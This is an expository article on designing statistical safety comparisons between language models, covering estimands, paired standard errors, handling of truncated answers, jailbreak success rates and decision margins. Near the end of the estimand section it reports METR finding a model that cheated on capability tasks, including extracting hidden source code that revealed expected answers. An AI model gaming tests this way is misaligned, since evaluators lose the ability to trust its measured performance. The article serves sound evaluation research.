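# Designing statistical comparisons of safety between AI models: the target quantity, the smallest difference that matters, and decisions from intervals

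## What a safety comparison measures and why the result is uncertain

A safety comparison between AI models is an experiment that estimates how much more often one model gives unsafe answers than another. The models are large language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon, but this training does not work for every request or every wording. A developer who wants to replace a model already in service therefore needs to compare the shares of harmful requests that the old and new models comply with.

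Evaluators can test a model on only a sample of possible requests, so the rates they measure differ from the true rates by chance. Before looking at any results, they need to decide which quantity to estimate, how large a difference would matter, how to compute the uncertainty, and what verdict each possible result will produce. The statistical ideas behind these choices date mostly from the 1920s and 1930s, but language-model evaluators adopted them only recently.

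### What evaluators compare

The simplest study compares two checkpoints. A checkpoint is one trained set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A more ambitious study compares two architectures, the designs from which developers build and train checkpoints. An evaluator can also keep the model fixed and change its scaffold, the software that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six models and 60,112 scored evaluations. One scaffold, which broke each task into pieces for separate calls and merged the answers, lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points (pp), with an uncertainty range of 6.4 to 8.1.

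The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Model A, now in service, is a dense transformer. The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a dense transformer uses all its main blocks of parameters for every token. Model B, the proposed replacement, is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few blocks of parameters, called "experts", and leaves the others idle, so only a small subset of the parameters is active at a time (Siddiky, 2026, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*). The developer wants B because this design makes a large model cheaper to run.

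The evaluator collects 250 harmful requests, writes each in 8 phrasings, and sends the resulting 2,000 prompts to both models, taking one answer per prompt from each.

### From answer to label

A judge then labels each of the 4,000 answers safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and in large evaluations it is usually a model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a typical setup for HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. The judge model receives a definition of harm (specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour) and labels the answer harmful or not harmful, with a short rationale.

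Some answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used three labels: refuse, comply, and partial, which meant limited information hedged with warnings. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of its answers and partially complied in another 10.9%. Its unsafe rate is 16.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and 5.9% if they don't, so an evaluator who decides how to count them after seeing the data can pick the result.

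In the example every answer is simply safe or unsafe, and the 2,000 prompts fall out as follows.

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A unsafe** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **A safe** | 76 | 1,804 | 1,880 |
| **Total** | 136 | 1,864 | 2,000 |

Model A is unsafe on 120 prompts, or 6.0%, and model B on 136, or 6.8%. The risk difference, B's rate minus A's, is +0.8 percentage points. A positive difference means B, the new model, is worse.

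### Where the variation comes from

The choice of the 250 requests is itself a matter of chance. Another team with the same brief would have written different ones, and both models would have scored a little differently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounts for this by treating the questions in an evaluation as draws from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. A model's true rate is its rate over that whole population, and the observed rate is an estimate of it.

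The answers vary too. A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and compliance in the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across different random seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% changed, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of the judge. Scores on whole benchmarks also vary. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluation statistics, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated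 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of running the comparison on two samples of the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero.

The judge can matter more than either. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model apply them to the same stored answers. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. A strict judge raises both models' rates, so some of this variation cancels in a comparison, but not all of it. In Zhang's results, GLM-5 is 2.1 pp worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of instructions and 1.8 pp better under another. Both gaps are larger than the 0.8 pp difference in the example.

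The last source of uncertainty is the training run. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its data, so a developer who repeats the same recipe gets a somewhat different model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, further trained small models on harmless data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a smaller difference. Two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to 2.3 pp in their unsafe rate on harmful prompts, which is still almost three times the gap between A and B. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied the initial training on large amounts of text.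 Using 150 small models, they found that repeating this training changes which attacks succeed as well as how often they do. If the developer trained B once, the 0.8 pp gap describes only that checkpoint, and a second training of B might have reversed the order of A and B.

Evaluators usually report the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, but not from the judge or the training run. Adding more prompts does not reduce the uncertainty from those last two sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated that differences among three judge models made up 43.8% of the variance in scores for 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In that study and a second one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that took the whole measurement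 pipeline into account. The omitted uncertainty may therefore be large, but these figures cannot be used as a correction factor for the example because they concern the scores themselves, and part of the judge's error cancels when two models are compared.

### The standard error, with and without pairing

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over many repetitions of the study. For an unsafe rate p from n independent prompts it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Model A's rate of 6.0% has a standard error of √(0.060 × 0.940/2,000), or 0.53 pp, and model B's rate of 6.8% has one of 0.56 pp. When two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

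√(0.53² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.77 pp

This figure would be right if each model had answered its own set of 2,000 prompts, but A and B answered the same prompts, and the evaluator can use that fact. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the situation to two students taking exams. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that one student is better.

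For a paired comparison the evaluator takes the difference prompt by prompt. It is +1 on the 76 prompts where only B was unsafe, −1 on the 60 where only A was, and 0 on the other 1,864. The mean of these 2,000 numbers is again 0.8 pp. Their variance is 136/2,000 − 0.008², or 0.0679, where 136 is the number of discordant pairs, 76 plus 60 (that it equals B's count of unsafe answers is a coincidence). The standard error is then

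√(0.0679/2,000) ≈ 0.58 pp

Pairing leaves the estimate unchanged and makes its standard error a quarter smaller. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 3,500 prompts per model to reach the same precision.

The gain comes from the 60 prompts on which both models failed. If A and B failed independently, we would expect about 8 such prompts (6.0% × 6.8% × 2,000). The other 52 or so arise because some prompts are hard for both models. In Miller's formula, the paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are each model's average score on a given prompt and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Pairing removes the noise that comes from prompts being hard or easy for both models, but it cannot remove the noise from sampling answers, because each model's answers are sampled independently.

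These ideas were already established in statistics, but they were largely new to language-model evaluation when Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published his paper in November 2024. At the time, evaluators usually printed the highest score in bold, often with no error bar. Miller illustrated the danger with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks and looks like the better choice, but in a paired analysis only one difference is clearly distinguishable from noise, and it favours Galleon. Because different models tend to do badly on the same questions, pairing reduces variance. Miller called this reduction "free" and recommended pairing wherever evaluators can apply it. He also recommended clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. These apply to our example, where eight phrasings of one request tend to succeed or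 fail together, so 0.58 pp understates the uncertainty.

Later work has mostly measured or extended what Miller proposed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired standard error from two models to many, and *evalci* implements the methods in software. Wang calculated how much the methods reduce the standard error in practice, using capability benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the standard error of a difference between typical models that solve about half the problems from 6 pp to 4 pp. Averaging several answers per question as well reduces it to between 1 and 2 pp. Averaging helps so much because, once pairing has removed the effect of shared question difficulty, randomness in the answers usually accounts for most of the remaining variance.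 Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example the two are 0.58 and 0.56 pp, so the invented numbers are realistic in at least this respect.

### Intervals, tests and wrong verdicts

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. With the paired standard error, the interval for the difference between B and A is −0.3 to +1.9 pp. If evaluators repeated the whole study many times and the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% is a property of this long series, not of any one interval. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,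 and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including professional statisticians and methodology teachers.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. In the example it is about 0.17. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is not. If one of the other assumptions is wrong, for example because the judge is harsher on B's style of writing than on A's, the p-value can be tiny even though the models are equally safe.

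A test can lead to a wrong verdict in two ways. The evaluator may report a difference between models that are equally safe, which is called a Type I error. If the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.05 limits this error, over many studies, to 5% of the cases in which there is no difference. The evaluator may also miss a difference that exists, a Type II error, which in a safety comparison can put the less safe model into service. The threshold does not limit how often this happens, which depends on the size of the true difference and the number of prompts.

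### Why "no significant difference" does not clear model B

With p = 0.17, a developer can accurately report that the evaluation found no significant difference in safety, but that finding does not justify going ahead with the replacement. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. The interval includes both zero and an increase of 1.9 pp, which would mean 19,000 additional unsafe answers for every million harmful requests.

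A non-significant result like this one could easily occur by chance even if B is worse. If B's true rate were 0.8 pp above A's, a study with a standard error of 0.58 pp would still come out non-significant about seven times in ten.

Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety also favors studies that are too small. If the evaluator had used 200 prompts and seen the same rates, the interval would have run from −2.8 to +4.4 pp, and a non-significant result would have been even easier to obtain. With 20,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval would be roughly +0.4 to +1.2 pp and the difference clearly significant. B would be equally safe in all three studies, so a developer who wants B approved, and who may approve it on a non-significant result, has an incentive to test as little as possible.

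Medical researchers faced this problem when they wanted to show that a simpler treatment works about as well as the standard one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that such trials do not follow the logic of a test for a difference. According to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so researchers instead test whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. To do the same, the developer has to specify the largest increase in unsafe answers that would be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper model. An increase of 1.9 pp may be tolerable for mild insults but unacceptable for instructions for making a weapon, even though the p-value is 0.17 in both cases.

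## Defining the quantity to be estimated

A developer needs to define the quantity being measured before deciding how large an increase in unsafe answers is acceptable. The gap of 0.8 pp between models A and B depends on which requests the evaluator wrote, how each model was set up, how many attempts it had, and how the evaluator counted answers that broke off halfway. Other choices can make the gap between the same two models much larger or even reverse its direction. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. An evaluator can usually define it in one paragraph.

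### What drug trials require

Drug researchers already have a standard for defining the quantity to be estimated. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) explains that it was needed because medical studies often used sophisticated methods to produce a precise number, such as a hazard ratio of 0.73, for a question so vague that nobody could tell what to do with the answer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, adopted the standard in November 2019 as its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). The European Medicines Agency, the US Food and Drug Administration and other regulators put it into effect soon afterwards.

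Under E9(R1), researchers describe the population, the treatments, the variable they will measure, the summary measure, and their strategy for intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and leaves the outcome missing or hard to interpret, such as death or a switch to another drug. Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials*, count all five as attributes of the estimand. Hernán and colleagues count four and treat the strategy for intercurrent events separately, but researchers must record the same information either way. The same information can be specified for a model evaluation.

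| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with a given disease | Harmful requests to which the result should apply |
| Treatment | A drug and dose, and the alternative | Two checkpoints, each with its settings and system prompt |
| Variable | Heart disease within five years | An unsafe answer within a stated number of attempts |
| Intercurrent events | The patient stops taking the drug | The answer is cut off, or the model cheats |
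| Summary measure | Difference in risk | Difference in unsafe rates |

The prompts take the place of the patients, with the convenient difference that an evaluator can give both treatments to the same prompt.

Hernán and colleagues criticise E9(R1) for starting from the intercurrent events. They argue that researchers should define the treatments and the outcome first, because otherwise nobody can tell what counts as an intercurrent event. A patient who stops taking a drug because of serious side effects has followed the protocol if the protocol tells patients to stop in that case. Similarly, a safety filter that blocks a model's answer is part of the treatment if the evaluator is studying the service users will get, but it interferes with the measurement if the evaluator is studying the bare model.

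### Which requests the result applies to

The evaluator can treat the 2,000 prompts as the whole population or as a sample from a larger one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) names the target quantity in each case. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

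The estimates are often nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt. B would then give exactly 16 more unsafe answers than A on these 2,000 prompts, a difference of 0.8 pp with no sampling uncertainty. As an estimate for harmful requests in general, that difference would still have a standard error of at least 0.58 pp from the choice of requests.

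Real models vary their answers to the same question, so estimates of benchmark accuracy are uncertain too, but less so than estimates of generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues compared 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that on one of these, the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who computes the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy and then makes a claim about requests in general will therefore report differences that a new set of requests might not reproduce. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of using the usual standard error for benchmark accuracy, when it is valid for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

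Keller and colleagues recommend a third method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. In their tests, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The developer who wants to replace A with B needs the generalized quantity, because users will send requests beyond the evaluator's 250. However, nobody has listed the population of "requests similar to these" or sampled from it at random. The evaluator can make it more definite by writing down the brief used to produce the requests: the categories of harm, the language, whether users disguise what they want, and how much each category should count. If fraud makes up half the test but a twentieth of the harmful requests the service receives, an unweighted rate gives fraud ten times its share of those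 requests.

The requests also need to be harmful, which evaluators sometimes fail to check. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safety training. Even without a jailbreak, models had complied with 31% to 52% of them. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that, of the ten prompts in the political activities category, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a comparison of A and B used prompts like these, the model that refused more harmless questions would look safer.

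### Checkpoint or architecture

The 0.8 pp gap is a difference between two checkpoints. Model A is dense and model B is a mixture of experts, but checkpoints usually also differ in training data, size and safety tuning, and the gap combines the effects of all of these. The study therefore cannot support the conclusion that mixture-of-experts models are less safe. The gap is still enough for the developer's decision, because the developer will deploy a whole checkpoint and does not need to know which of its features caused the unsafe answers.

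Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) provide a real example of such a pair in *PSYCHOSAFE*. They aimed to make models refuse dangerous requests more supportively, for instance by referring a suicidal user to a helpline. Most of their experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model. To check whether their results depended on the architecture, they repeated the safety tests on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

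They ran each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), with a generic one-line prompt, and with a long prompt about supportive refusals. One benchmark, SORRY-Bench, supplied 403 unsafe instructions and 19 altered versions of each, such as translations, ciphers and attempts at persuasion. Another, XSTest, supplied 200 unsafe requests. Subtracting the dense model's unsafe rate from that of the mixture-of-experts model gives these differences in percentage points, where a positive number means that the mixture of experts did worse:

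| System prompt | SORRY-Bench, original wording | SORRY-Bench, altered wording | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Generic | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Supportive refusals | +0.3 | −1.3 | +11.5 |

Most of these gaps are small. With 403 prompts and rates of around 15%, the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 2.5 pp, so chance could explain any of the differences in the first column. Barmina and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two models behave similarly on SORRY-Bench. The one large gap is on XSTest with the long prompt, where the dense model refused 78.5% of the unsafe requests and the mixture-of-experts model refused 67.0%.

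Barmina and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on their supportive refusals. On the same XSTest requests, with the same long prompt, the fine-tuned dense model refused 26.5% and the fine-tuned mixture of experts 41.0%. Both had learned to refuse in the domains covered by the training data but had become worse at refusing elsewhere. The mixture of experts was therefore 11.5 pp worse than the dense model before fine-tuning and 14.5 pp better after. The architectures were the same in both comparisons, so neither gap can be the effect of architecture alone.

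To estimate that effect, a developer would have to train both designs on the same data, apply the same safety tuning, and repeat the process several times for each design, because training runs vary. The developer would also have to decide how to match the models' sizes. A mixture-of-experts model can match a dense model in total parameters or in active parameters but not in both, and each choice defines a different estimand.

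The table is also a reason to include the system prompt in the description of the treatment, along with the temperature, any scaffold and the exact model version. The name may not identify the version if the model runs on someone else's servers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, warn that providers can alter a model's behaviour by changing its numerical precision or serving software while keeping the same name.

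### One attempt or many

In the running example, each model gets one attempt at each prompt. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so many evaluators report the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. They call this the attack success rate, but they also use that name for the share that succeeded on a single attempt.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. To see how much this matters, set the earlier numbers aside and suppose that A fails 5% of the time on every prompt, while B fails half the time on 10% of the prompts and never on the rest. On a single attempt both models have an unsafe rate of 5%. Over ten attempts, the share of prompts with at least one failure is

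A: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

B: 10% × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 10%

With a hundred attempts per prompt, A fails at least once on more than 99% of the prompts, while B still fails on only 10%. Which model is safer depends on which users and which harms the developer is worried about. B is much better against a persistent attacker who may want anything. If ordinary users ask only once, the two models produce equally many unsafe answers. And if B's failures are all on the prompts about weapons, the developer may prefer A regardless of the averages.

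Real models' scores can also have equal averages but different patterns. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on both of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their scores varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat that mixed the two kinds of success rate. For the paper's own method, the reported rate was 89%, based on sampling 392 answers to each harmful prompt across 49 settings and having a scoring model pick the most harmful one. For the rival method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the reported rate was 31%, based on one answer per prompt. A prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in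 392 attempts, so the paper's method could have scored higher without being any better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

They then repeated the experiment on Llama 2 chat models with more careful record-keeping. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while many others worked less often than before. These changes nearly cancelled out in the single-attempt rate, but more prompts succeeded at least once over repeated attempts. In another test, they sent 160 plain prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for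 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues use cases like these to derive two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying estimands, and the measured rates must be valid measurements of them. Using more prompts or getting narrower confidence intervals doesn't help meet either condition. The argument applies to evaluators who want to compare rates, not to testers who only want to find examples of bad behaviour.

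The judge can break the condition of valid measurement even when the estimands match. Let α be the true unsafe rate, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and FPR the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe. The measured rate will then on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give unsafe answers 50% of the time and a judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge labels 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and 16% of its safe answers as unsafe, but 90% and 30% of the second's. The estimand should therefore refer to answers that are unsafe under a written definition, and the judge's labels should be treated as an imperfect measurement of whether an answer is unsafe.

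### Truncated answers and cheating

Evaluators usually limit the length of answers to control cost. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, allowed 1,024 tokens. A model that reaches the limit stops mid-sentence, perhaps just before the harmful part. In the running example, this happened to 40 of B's answers and none of A's. The judge labelled all 40 safe because they contained nothing usable yet, and the table in the previous section includes them as safe. A gave complete, unsafe answers to 10 of the same 40 prompts. The evaluator could count the 40 prompts in three ways.

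| Rule for the 40 prompts | A unsafe | B unsafe | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count B's answers as safe | 120 of 2,000 | 136 of 2,000 | +0.8 pp | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| Exclude the prompts | 110 of 1,960 | 136 of 1,960 | +1.3 pp | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Count B's answers as unsafe | 120 of 2,000 | 176 of 2,000 | +2.8 pp | +1.6 to +4.0 |

The intervals use the paired standard error but still do not account for the clustering of phrasings. The choice of rule affects only 2% of B's answers, but it determines whether the difference is statistically significant and changes its size by more than a factor of three.

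Excluding the 40 prompts on which B's answers were truncated leaves a comparison on the easier prompts. A was unsafe on 25% of the excluded prompts and on 6% of the whole set, so B's truncated answers came disproportionately from prompts on which models tend to fail.

Each of these rules corresponds to a strategy in E9(R1) for intercurrent events, as Remiro-Azócar and colleagues summarise them. A *treatment policy* strategy uses whatever outcome follows, including any effect of the event. Here, the evaluator labels the text that the user would have received, which gives a difference of +0.8 pp. A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so B fails if its answer is unsafe or truncated, and the difference is +2.8 pp. A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the population to cases in which the event would not occur. Excluding the 40 prompts approximates this and gives +1.3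 pp.

The *hypothetical* strategy asks what the outcome would have been without the event. In a drug trial, researchers need unverifiable assumptions to answer this, because nobody can go back and keep a patient on a drug. An evaluator can raise the length limit and generate the 40 answers again. The result would lie between +0.8 and +2.8 pp, depending on how many of the new answers are unsafe. The remaining strategy, *while on treatment*, uses only data from before the event, which for a single answer again means labelling the text before the cut.

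Hernán and colleagues object to two of the five strategies. They argue that "while on treatment" is a rule for handling data and does not define a quantity. They also see little use in principal strata, because doctors cannot identify the patients who belong to one. This second objection also applies to the example. Nobody knows before sending a prompt whether B will finish its answer, so the developer can't use an unsafe rate that covers only the prompts B finishes answering.

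The choice between the other strategies depends on how the developer will run the service. If users will face the same length limit as the evaluator, they will see the truncated text, and counting it as safe is defensible, although a user could ask the model to continue. If the service will allow longer answers, the evaluator should generate the 40 answers again with the longer limit. Answers missing for technical reasons, such as a failed connection, are a separate matter because E9(R1) does not treat missing data as an intercurrent event. The evaluator can usually send the prompt again.

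Cheating raises the same problem on a larger scale. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

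If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The Decoder pointed out that the choice of rule therefore determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol falls below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had earlier put at 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it had set its standard rule before the test, which makes it harder to suspect that anyone picked the rule to suit the result.

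### Difference, ratio or pooled score

If model A gives unsafe answers to 6.0% of harmful requests and model B to 6.8%, an evaluator can report a difference of 0.8 percentage points (pp) or a ratio of 1.13, meaning that B gives 13% more unsafe answers. If a harder set of requests doubled both rates, the difference would double but the ratio would stay the same, so a ratio may carry over better from a test to real use. But the ratio doesn't show how much harm is at stake. Rates of 0.060% and 0.068% also have a ratio of 1.13, but B would then add 80 unsafe answers per million harmful requests instead of 8,000. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts unsafe or safe answers. B gives 13% more unsafe answers than A but only 0.9% fewer safe ones, and a developer could accurately report either figure. The difference is 0.8 pp whichever answers are counted, which makes it the better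 primary measure here.

A harder question is whether to combine several benchmarks into one safety score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied what such a score would measure. They used item response theory, a method from the testing of people. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each prompt as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model gives the desired answer is

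P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the ability equals the difficulty, the probability is one half. The larger a is, the more sharply the question separates models just below that level from models just above it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on eight safety benchmarks and then tested how many underlying factors were needed to explain the pattern across 134 models with complete data. A single factor, which should have been enough if safety were one property, explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%, and the three-factor version was the first to fit well by conventional standards. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but clearly correlated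 with contextual harm (0.65).

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle the exact number of factors, and one version of the analysis supported only two. They also caution that the factor names summarise which benchmarks go together and may not correspond to real traits. The finding that one factor is too few looks more secure, because some benchmark scores are negatively correlated. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. The same trade-off appears within one model in Barmina and colleagues' results, where the long system prompt raised the dense model's refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%.

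An average over such benchmarks depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a new model refuses more prompts of every kind, and so its failure rate is 5 pp lower than the old model's on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench but 8 pp higher on OR-Bench-Hard. A plain average of the three differences is −0.7 pp, and the new model looks better. If the evaluator first averages HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, on the grounds that they measure nearly the same thing, the result is +1.5 pp and the new model looks worse. If the evaluator pools all the prompts, OR-Bench-Hard gets the most weight because it has the most prompts, and the result is +3.3 pp. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and to justify the weights in any combined score. It is simpler to choose one kind of failure for the primary estimand and leave the others for secondary comparisons.

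Item response theory can also shorten a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's refusal strictness more accurately with 25 well-chosen prompts than with 25 random ones. The typical error was still 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost six times the gap between A and B. Such a short test is useful for frequent checks during training, but it could not answer the developer's question.

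### The full estimand

For the running example, assume that the service will use the same length limit as the test. The evaluator could then write:

> The primary estimand is the probability that checkpoint B gives an unsafe answer minus the probability that checkpoint A does, in percentage points. The population is all harmful requests in English that fit the written brief for the 250 test requests. Every request counts equally, and so does every phrasing within a request. Each checkpoint runs without a scaffold, with the planned service's system prompt, temperature and length limit, and gets one attempt at a single message. An answer is unsafe if it contains specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, whatever label the judge gives it. If the length limit cuts an answer off, the text the user would have received counts as the answer. If a technical fault prevents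 an answer, the evaluator sends the prompt again.

Under this definition the estimate is +0.8 pp. The evaluator can also report the +2.8 pp, which estimates how much more often B produces an unsafe or unfinished answer, provided that the plan named this in advance as a separate question.

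## Choosing the smallest difference that matters

After writing down the estimand, the developer has to decide how large an increase in unsafe answers would justify keeping model A. Statisticians call the smallest difference that would change a decision the *smallest effect of interest*, or the *margin* when they use it as the boundary in a decision rule.

Daniël Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the idea to a 1954 paper by Hodges and Lehmann and illustrates it with a study of 22 women. The researchers suspected that women's faces redden slightly during the fertile phase of their cycle and that men find this attractive. They found the reddening, but it was too faint for men to see, so the hypothesis failed even though the difference was real. The smallest difference that mattered in that study was the smallest the human eye can detect, but in a safety comparison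 it has to be based on the consequences of the additional unsafe answers.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The margin is the increase the developer is unwilling to accept. The expected effect is the developer's best guess of the true difference, perhaps +0.5 pp because the last replacement produced that difference. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually detect. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.6 pp for the 2,000 prompts in the example.

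The margin defines how large a difference is acceptable, and the expected difference should not determine it. A developer who expects B to be 3 pp worse has a reason to worry about B, but no reason to set the margin at 4 pp. The expected difference does matter when choosing the number of prompts, because a true difference close to the margin takes more prompts to distinguish from it.

If the margin is the minimum detectable effect, a developer can relax the safety standard by testing less. At the rates in the example, the margin would be 5.2 pp with 200 prompts, 1.6 pp with 2,000 and 0.5 pp with 20,000. Lakens accepts such margins for some purposes. A researcher who repeats an earlier experiment can test whether the effect is smaller than any the earlier study could reliably have detected, which is useful when the original researchers never stated what would prove them wrong. But he points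 out that ruling out the effects a field's usual sample sizes can detect answers only a question about resources; it doesn't show that smaller effects are unimportant.

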